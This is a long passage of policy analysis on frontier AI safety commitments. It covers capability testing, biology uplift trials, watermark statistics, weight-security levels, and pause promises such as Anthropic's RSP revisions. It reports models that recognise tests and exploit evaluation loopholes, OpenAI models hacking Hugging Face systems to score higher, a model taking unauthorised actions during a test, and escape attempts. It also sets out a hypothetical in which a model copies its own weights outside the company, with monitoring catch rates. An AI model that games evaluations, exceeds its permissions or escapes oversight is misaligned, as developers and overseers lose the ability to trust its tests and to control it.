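The distance between the median and the ceiling roughly measures the adoption gap, because at least one competitor has already made each of the missing commitments. It is largest for governance, where seven of the twelve firms scored zero on internal audit and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had favoured both practices.

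The ceiling for risk analysis is low, and no firm has shown how to exceed it. One interpretation, which Stelling and colleagues suggest, is that nobody yet knows how to do risk analysis well. Their finding on loss of control is consistent with this, since firms mostly offered research directions where they should have described safeguards. But lack of knowledge doesn't explain why every firm scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, because a company can write down a number without any scientific discovery. It may prefer not to because critics could hold it to that number.

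The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts reached a similar view in July 2026. It gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The panel recommended that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each make their thresholds measurable, which every signatory had agreed to do in Seoul two years earlier.

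## Three listed practices and whether anyone knew how to do them

A week before sixteen companies promised in Seoul to implement "current best practices", the British government published a scientific report that cast doubt on several of those practices. In October 2023, it had released a discussion paper on frontier AI that raised similar doubts, a day before it published its catalogue of safety practices.

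The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* describes two technical problems as unsolved. One is robustness, a system's ability to keep working properly in situations unlike its training data, including when a user is trying to make it misbehave. Researchers had published thousands of papers on this problem without solving it. The other is the "specification problem", how to stop AI systems from pursuing unintended goals. Because programmers can't write a goal such as "be helpful but harmless" directly in code, developers train models to score well on measures of human preference. *Frontier AI* warns that this may not work for highly advanced systems.

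It calls safety testing "ad-hoc, with no established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practices". It is milder about watermarks, which it describes as not yet fully reliable. On security, it mainly says that developers would need to spend much more to defend themselves against the best-resourced attackers.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published before the Seoul summit, had 75 contributors, and 30 countries had nominated experts to advise on it. It concluded that no known method gave strong assurances against harm from general-purpose AI, and that existing methods had not reliably prevented even overtly harmful outputs. Tests were spot checks that often missed hazards, and developers understood little about how their own models worked. The report was meant to inform the discussions in Seoul, according to the UK government's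 accompanying announcement, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, but it doesn't seem to have affected the list of best practices, which dropped even the reservation about testing that the White House text had included.

Calling something a best practice conflates whether a willing firm could have done it with the methods available at the time and whether firms actually did it. If firms could have done it and didn't, there is an adoption gap. If no firm could have done it, there is a knowledge gap, and a low compliance score means little. Whether a firm could have done it depends on what the practice is for, since a bicycle lock that deters a passing teenager may delay a professional thief by less than a minute.

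### From a test score to a claim about danger

All three lists include testing models for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of hard questions about virology, more than most virologists would. A firm that wants to conclude that the model could help an amateur release a dangerous virus has to make several inferences:

1. The questions are a fair sample of what the model knows.
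2. The model will perform in ordinary use as it did in the test.
3. A person with little training can get the same knowledge out of it and recognise its mistakes.
4. That person can then do the work with real equipment and living cells.
5. Someone who can do the work would also obtain the materials, avoid detection and want to cause harm.

The second inference can make a model look safer than it is. The UK government pointed out that users often discover abilities that testers missed. Better prompts, added tools or a little further training can also improve a finished model cheaply. A newer problem is that a model may behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues wrote that by early 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

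Errors in the third and fourth inferences can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Two studies from February 2026 tested these inferences separately. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from approximately 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate appears to be an odds ratio, because the share of correct answers rose about three and a half times. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On long written questions about virology, AI made no clear difference.

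In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to work in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

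The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is far from the large benefit that the computer-based study might suggest, though a difference of one person is no evidence that AI made novices do worse.

The participants' experience helps to explain the difference. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at that task, against 55.3% of the group without AI. For assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, which an expert might have noticed but a novice often couldn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.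 Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as somewhat less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people in either group completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

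A firm would need four numbers to calculate expected deaths from misuse, and one of them is the added chance of success. The largest public trial of its kind could not establish whether that number was above zero. The trial also left out the fifth inference, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

Trials like this are also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A firm that releases models every few months can't wait that long for each one, so it will rely mostly on written tests, whose connection to laboratory work is in doubt. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences and people are getting better at using AI.

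In 2023 a willing firm could therefore have tested its models, and several did, but it could not have said with much confidence what the results meant for the public. Some of that ignorance was avoidable, because randomised trials are an old method and a rich company could have paid for one. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and they were tiny or short. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the 2025 trial two years after its founding members had promised the White House that they would test for biological risks.

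Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This was a sensible response to inconclusive tests. A weak test can justify more caution much more easily than it can justify less, since a model may have passed only because the test was poor. None of the lists distinguishes between these two uses.

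Outsiders have trouble checking how a firm interprets its test results. Letting auditors in requires no scientific discovery, but Bengio noted in 2024 that companies often denied independent auditors the access they needed for a rigorous assessment. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* summarises a similar finding from two years later, that developers often keep control of key information.

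### How a watermark works and why editing weakens it

The watermarks that AI companies have worked on are usually statistical, not the visible stamps many people imagine. Text provides the simplest example, although the White House and Seoul promises cover only sound and pictures.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a set of likely ones. In one common watermark design, the developer's software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then makes the green words slightly more likely. The division changes after every word, so a reader sees nothing odd. Someone with the key can reconstruct each division and count the green words.

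Text written by someone who doesn't know the key should be about half green. In 200 words, that is about 100 green words, and the count will usually fall between 86 and 114. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 70%, or 140 words. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts of that length would contain so many, so a text that does is almost certainly watermarked.

Suppose someone rewrites the text thoroughly. Each new word has an even chance of being green, and it also changes the division for the word that follows, so an edit can disturb two positions. If rewriting disturbs 120 of the 200 positions, about 60 of those will be green. The other 80 keep their 70% share and contribute 56, so the total falls to about 116.

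| Marked text | Words | Green words | Chance that an unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 200 | 140 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| Thoroughly rewritten | 200 | 116 | About 1 in 70 |
| Unedited but short | 20 | 14 | About 1 in 17 |

A university that treated 116 green words as proof of cheating would catch many of the rewritten essays, but it would also wrongly flag about 140 of every 10,000 essays that students had written themselves. It could protect honest students by requiring 130 green words, but it would then miss nearly all the rewritten essays. A developer could favour green words more strongly, which would make the mark harder to remove but the writing worse. Some text, such as a quotation or a list of capital cities, leaves the model so little choice of words that it can hardly carry a mark.

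Watermarks in pictures and recordings work on a similar principle. Software spreads a pattern of tiny changes across the file, and a detector adds them up. Cropping, compressing or redrawing a picture removes part of the pattern or buries it in noise. Attached data, the other method on the lists, can record in detail where a file came from. But it is stored separately from the picture itself, so it is lost when a program saves only the picture, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

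A picture without a watermark may be a photograph, or it may come from a company that doesn't use watermarks or a model that someone runs on their own computer. Watermarks can therefore help to show that AI made something, but not that a person did. To show that, cameras and news organisations would have to label authentic material.

The White House text had asked for "robust" methods. A willing firm could have kept this promise in part, by marking its output so that ordinary users and researchers could recognise it, but it could not have produced a mark that survived determined removal. Bengio called watermarks useful against disinformation but wrote that moderately sophisticated actors could usually circumvent them. The people most worth catching are the most likely to try to remove the mark.

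More recent evidence is slightly more encouraging about the first purpose. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that November, concluded that watermarks and related techniques can help researchers trace the output of AI systems and verify human-made content "when properly used and consistently applied". No single firm can ensure that consistency. If nine companies mark their pictures and a tenth does not, anyone who wants an unmarked picture will go to the tenth, and the nine will have paid to label mostly harmless material.

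Firms nevertheless adopted provenance marking more widely than anything else the White House had asked for, according to Wang and colleagues' scores for the end of 2024. A promise to attach marks is visible and easy to make and announce, and a firm can keep it with a method that works well only when users are honest.

The UK government warned that wider use of watermarking might also require new bodies to set standards and verify material, and that involving the largest companies in this work could give them more power.

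### Five levels of security

Protecting model weights is different, because people have guarded valuable files for decades. The lists included this practice but did not specify how secure the weights should be, or against whom. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) was the fullest attempt to answer those questions, published in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts for the report, including staff of AI companies and national security officials. The report identified 38 ways of attacking a company to steal its weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

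| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures | Experts' views of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Two-step logins, basic training for staff | Broad agreement |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keeping weights only on servers, outside security reviews | Broad agreement |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the firm's own insiders | A programme to detect insider threats, software that lets staff use weights without copying them | Disagreement about details |
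| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence | Deep disagreement |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence | Deep disagreement, and not yet achievable |

The levels are cumulative, so a firm at level 3 should also have everything from levels 1 and 2. A strong defence in one place cannot make up for a weak one elsewhere. Excellent software does not protect against an employee who can carry out a copy, and a guarded vault does not protect a second copy left on an ordinary server.

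The White House promise on model weights corresponds roughly to parts of the first three levels. Limiting access to people who need it is a level 1 measure, while a full insider-threat programme first appears at level 3. These measures cost money and inconvenience engineers, but none requires new science, so a willing firm could have kept the promise in July 2023. RAND reported that many organisations, including some outside AI, had already adopted many of the measures at the lower levels.

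Firms disclose so little about weight security that it is hard to say whether they did so. At least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked by the time RAND published its study.

At the top of the scale, the main problem was a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of adoption. RAND said that level 5 was not possible at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Experts disagreed about what it would take. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

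One argument concerned limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Such limits would hinder theft much more than normal use, because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes while its answers are short. If the weights take up two terabytes and special hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, the model could still send about 17,000 words of answers a second, but a thief would need about 230 days to extract all the weights.

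If a million people used the model at once, each receiving five words a second, the hardware would have to allow about 30 megabytes of output a second. At that rate, a thief could copy the whole model in under 19 hours. Some of RAND's experts called such limits on output extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others called them ineffective and harmful to business. With these invented numbers, both groups could be right, the first about a model that only a company's own researchers use and the second about a popular product. Dividing the service among many separately limited machines would help, but each machine would hold another copy of the model to guard.

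The experts agreed more about confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a computer is working on it. RAND described it as a major improvement that was feasible in the near term, though not yet ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

### What firms had reached by 2026

Part of the progress since then has been finding out what is missing. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from leading AI companies, wants those companies to be able to reach RAND's level 5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is its first draft of the requirements. They are meant to defend against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and the support of a state.

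The target date implies that no firm had reached level 5 in early 2026, though the draft does not give any company's current level. Its acknowledged contributors include the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is at least a sign that those companies take the goal seriously.

The draft requires AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or gets hold of the hardware. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on a separate processor for part of this protection, and chip makers' security claims generally excluded physical attacks. The draft also requires firms to screen outside data for hidden attacks on the models they train, but Thiergart and colleagues say that detecting these reliably is still an open research problem. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help,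 or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between data centres against such attackers. If nobody can secure the link, companies may have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model in several places.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat. Many defences against spies would also work against such a model, but the first draft contains no measures specifically for it.

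Even perfect protection for the weights would leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods and design knowledge used to improve models. A company can lock weights in a few places, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents and employees' heads, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. A rival that learns enough may be able to train a similar model without stealing anything from a server. The lists contained much less about protecting this knowledge than about protecting weights.

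### Whether a practice matures through use

A defender of the lists can accept most of this and still think governments were right to ask for unproven practices. Surgery, aviation and computer security all began with crude methods, which people improved by using them and studying the failures. If governments had asked only for proven practices, firms would have had little reason to test models, and the tests might be no better today. British officials took roughly this view when they asked firms to help develop the methods in their catalogue.

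Biology provides good evidence for this. Before the 2025 trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices without AI and 27% with it would complete the central tasks. Both predictions were far too high. Expectations about individual tasks were also wrong. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. A written test could not have shown this. The next team can recruit more people, allow more time and measure progress step by step.

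Security also provides some support. In 2024, RAND's outline of security level 5 included measures that nobody had yet developed, and its experts disagreed about what the level required. By 2026, engineers from competing firms had helped draft specifications for chips, buildings and networks, along with a list of open questions. A chip designer can work from a specific request, such as one for memory that the main processor cannot read, though drafting specifications is not the same as reaching level 5.

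Effort has often failed to produce a reliable method. Researchers had already published thousands of papers on robustness when the UK government called it unsolved. Testing before release has become harder in some respects since 2023, despite much more practice, because the models have changed as well as the tests. A company's next model may be able to recognise a test that worked on the last one.

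People also learn from practice only if they find out when they have failed, and a security team may not. RAND noted that the most advanced intrusions typically go on for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told its researchers that victims and governments never reveal the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. A firm with poor security could lose its model weights and spend the next three years believing that its methods worked. Watermarks have a similar problem, since a detector gives no alert when it misses a fake.

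A weak practice could also become permanent. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Once a practice is on an official list, a firm gets credit for doing it whether or not it works, and its staff have less reason to look for something better.

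The argument for starting early is therefore strongest where someone will check the practice against the real outcome, as Hong and colleagues did when they compared what AI can do in written tests with what people could do at a laboratory bench. It is also strong where waiting would make success impossible. Thiergart and colleagues point out that secure buildings and chips take years to develop, and that a company can't influence a chip's design after its maker has finished it. A firm that orders nothing until experts agree on level 5 will probably have to run its most dangerous models on hardware not designed to protect them.

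## The promise to stop when risks cannot be reduced

A company whose safeguards aren't ready can also delay building or releasing a model. The promise to stop is the only item on the government lists that a company can keep even when nobody knows of an adequate safeguard, because the company can choose not to train the model. The White House list does not include this promise. The British and Seoul lists do, but their versions differ in ways that matter most when no adequate safeguard is known.

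### Preparing to pause and promising to stop

In its catalogue, the UK government asked firms to "prepare to pause" in case a model reached a risk threshold before the promised mitigations were in place. Officials also pointed out that nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. For such a model, the decision to stop has to come before release.

Paragraph IV of the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, is firmer. In extreme cases, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at ..." if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

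The two texts also differ on when a firm should stop. Suppose a firm promises to install a filter and identity checks before it releases a model that is good at hacking. It installs both on time, then finds that criminals get past them easily. The firm has no reason to pause under the British wording, because the promised mitigations are in place, but it must stop under the Seoul wording because the risk is still too high.

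British officials foresaw that mitigations might not reduce risk enough. They advised firms to reassess the remaining risk and decide whether they needed more mitigations, but did not say what a firm should do if nobody knew of any. One standard they suggested, reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", could allow the firm to continue, because a risk that nobody knows how to reduce further is arguably already that low.

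Paragraph IV is less clear when the evidence is inconclusive. It allows a firm to continue only if the firm assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. A firm with ambiguous test results can't honestly make that assessment, so it should stop. But it also can't say that mitigation is impossible, so the ban "in the extreme" would not obviously apply. Because tests of AI models are so often inconclusive, the duty to make an assessment is probably more important than the ban.

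### How a lack of knowledge becomes a duty to stop

Suppose a company fears that its next model might copy its own weights to a computer outside the company. With invented numbers, paragraph IV might work like this:

1. Before training, the company sets a threshold. Its monitoring software must catch at least 99 of 100 simulated escapes.
2. It trains the model, tells it to try to escape, and counts the results. The software catches 90.
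3. Engineers add every improvement they know of, and the software catches 94.
4. Nobody at the company or anywhere else knows how to do better. The company may not release the model or develop it further.
5. It stays stopped until someone invents better monitoring, or finds another way to show that the risk is low enough.

The company did not need to know at the start how to catch 99 escapes, or whether anyone would ever find a way. If it had promised only to test its models and publish the results, it could have reported the 94 and released the model. Because it had promised to stop, it could earn nothing from the model until it learned how to catch 99, so it had a good reason to pay for the research.

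However, the company could avoid stopping in several ways. It could have set the threshold at 90, since the Seoul text leaves that choice to each firm. It could also judge weak evidence generously. If it ran only 20 simulated escapes, software that misses one in ten would still catch all 20 about one time in eight. Or it might argue that a real escape would be harder than a simulated one, which may be true, but the people judging that argument will lose money if they reject it.

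The company could also lower the threshold to 94 after seeing the results. The Seoul text lets firms change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", if they publish their reasons, and those paragraphs include the promise to stop. Such a change is sometimes right, because a company sets its first thresholds before it knows much about the danger. But if it can rewrite the promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive, the promise offers little protection when people most need it.

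### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had made its own promise to stop. *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's commitment to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level. During a pause, the company could use its strongest permitted models to help develop safeguards for the next ones. It also hoped rivals would adopt similar policies and compete on safety.

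The May 2025 version of the commitment, which METR quotes, was more specific. Anthropic said that if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If it couldn't find any, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any new model that was at least as capable, until its security was good enough.

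The policy had always contained an exception. Williams and Freund describe its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that gives their own views. In 2023 the exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

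By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to apply one of its thresholds, which was a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and the new version no longer contained that threshold.

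Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The main changes, as Williams and Freund set them out, were these:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept risks acceptable | No general promise to pause |
| Security against leading states (RAND's level 4) | A commitment for more dangerous models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
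| Threshold for AI that does AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| What Anthropic must do at that threshold | At the entry-level threshold, explain how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Pursue goals in its own safety roadmap; a "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation to the industry |
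| Plans for future models | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Public reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

Anthropic also kept a narrower duty to delay, which applies to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection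 is at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The public would most need somebody to stop in such a race, which is also when stopping would hurt Anthropic the most.

### Why Anthropic changed it, and what others thought

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible firms would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but wanted to prepare for it.

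Williams and Freund report another reason. Reaching a threshold could force the company into expensive safeguards or a pause, so it had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached one. Anyone who promises to stop and also judges the evidence has this incentive. The events of February 2026 fit that description, though the dates don't prove that Anthropic dropped the threshold to avoid crossing it. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though the threshold didn't oblige it to.

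Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

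Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind; keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its own models added; or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred an open explanation to a promise the company would not keep. They also thought the new risk reports were valuable, particularly because the reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

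They still thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. Governments will not react the same way if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high but justifies the release. If competition is the obstacle, they added, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as requiring its board to approve the release of very capable models.

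Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was binding, and others thought it had been stronger than the company now suggested. The new version's honesty is an improvement, but it doesn't answer these complaints. If Anthropic would not have kept its promise under pressure, people who relied on it between 2023 and 2026 were less safe than they thought. Anyone who defends the new version as more honest should also doubt similar promises from other companies, which face the same pressure.

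The revised policy is also hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which contains no exception for a firm whose rivals do not stop. Yet Anthropic probably did not break the Seoul agreement by adopting the policy, because it published its reasons, as the agreement requires when a firm changes its approach.

### If one firm stops and the others do not

If one company pauses and nothing else changes, the total risk of catastrophe falls, even if its rivals continue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and that each of its two rivals' models has a 5% chance. If all three go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 11.6%. If the careful company stops, the chance falls to about 9.8%.

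The pause does harm only if it makes the rivals more dangerous. They may have been using the careful company's safety research, or copying its practices to avoid looking worse. If each rival's risk rises from 5% to 7% without that influence, the total risk becomes 13.5%, and the company would have done better to continue. If each rival's risk rises to only about 6%, the pause leaves the total unchanged.

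Anthropic's case therefore depends on how much it influences other firms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that a particular safety practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. His account makes some influence plausible, but it doesn't show that the influence outweighs the danger from Anthropic's own models and from the pressure they put on rivals to hurry.

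If nobody knows how to make the next generation of models safe, a firm that keeps its promise to stop might have to wait for years while others build them. Nate Soares, who criticized the companies' policies in 2023, proposed that governments address this by setting limits that would bind every developer.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everybody slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. One way out is for a firm to promise to stop if the others do. This works only if firms can check on one another and someone is willing to go first. If every company adopted Anthropic's rule about matching competitors and waited for strong evidence that all the others had good safeguards, none would have to stop.

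On paper, the Seoul commitments avoided this problem, because sixteen firms made the same promise on the same day and none made it conditional on the others. But some important competitors never signed, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the signatories kept the promise.

Anthropic has since floated the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. It said the leading companies would need to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down, but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

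In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government in a letter to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. The letter supports Anthropic's claim that firms find it hard to stop alone, since even people running the leading companies were asking for outside help.

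### Halting clauses at other companies

The Seoul promise covers both developing and deploying a model. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks had both. They belonged to Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The clauses of three of these companies, in the wording that METR recorded, are quite different:

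| Company | When it stops | What allows it to continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It holds back release at its "High" level of capability and halts development at "Critical" | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk; its leadership makes the final decision and may accept remaining risks |
| Google DeepMind | It does not proceed with a model that has reached a critical level unless it considers the risk acceptable | Mitigations that reduce the risk to an appropriate level, and security that it judges adequate |
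| Microsoft | It pauses development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Mitigation practices that "evolve to meet the risk" |

Microsoft's clause is the closest to paragraph IV. It applies when nobody knows how to reduce a risk enough and ends when someone does, but Microsoft decides what counts as reducing the risk "sufficiently".

OpenAI's clause requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet the standard. On its own, the clause would let OpenAI resume once it had described the safeguards, before anyone had shown that they worked. Another passage limits this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

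Google DeepMind's clause is the most flexible. Under it, security can be adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds the protection of other models with similar capabilities or risks. If every leading company protected its models equally badly, each could judge its own security adequate on this basis. Google DeepMind's policy therefore already included the comparison with rivals that Anthropic made central to its own policy in 2026.

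In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The panel described the changes as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. These companies wrote four of the six frameworks that had covered both halves of the Seoul promise. The panel did not assess the other two companies, Microsoft and G42. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel includes prominent critics of the industry. But Anthropic's own documents confirm the change in at least its case.

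### What companies did in 2026

As the written promises weakened, companies began to pause development more often. The earliest pauses followed accidents. During an internal test, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

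Both companies used measures they already understood to make a repeat less likely. According to Nolan, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system to block attempts to escape from tests, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. The companies' pauses gave them time to adopt these measures. They did not have to wait for a solution to the underlying problem, which both companies traced partly to training that rewards a model for completing a task by unwanted means.

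In November, Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an accident. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

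This looks much like the conditional pause that Anthropic promised in 2023, since the company set a standard, found that it fell short and stopped. But Amodei described the standard as a new decision, and he did not attribute the delay to any threshold set under the Seoul commitments. With a published threshold, outsiders would also know what conditions must be met before training resumes, whereas here they know mainly the earliest date. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway.

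The delay may also do little to slow dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this estimate was slightly too low. The figure is small partly because Anthropic delayed one stage of training while its research continued. It also doesn't measure the improvements in security and alignment that were the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in those six weeks, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

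Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland's group projected that this would do more than the pretraining delay, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

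OpenAI and Anthropic each paused for weeks in 2026 and remained among the leaders, which is evidence against the idea that a company will fall behind if it stops and its rivals don't. But weeks may be far too short if a company stops because nobody knows how to make a model safe. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which no company could manage alone and which would probably require an agreement with China.

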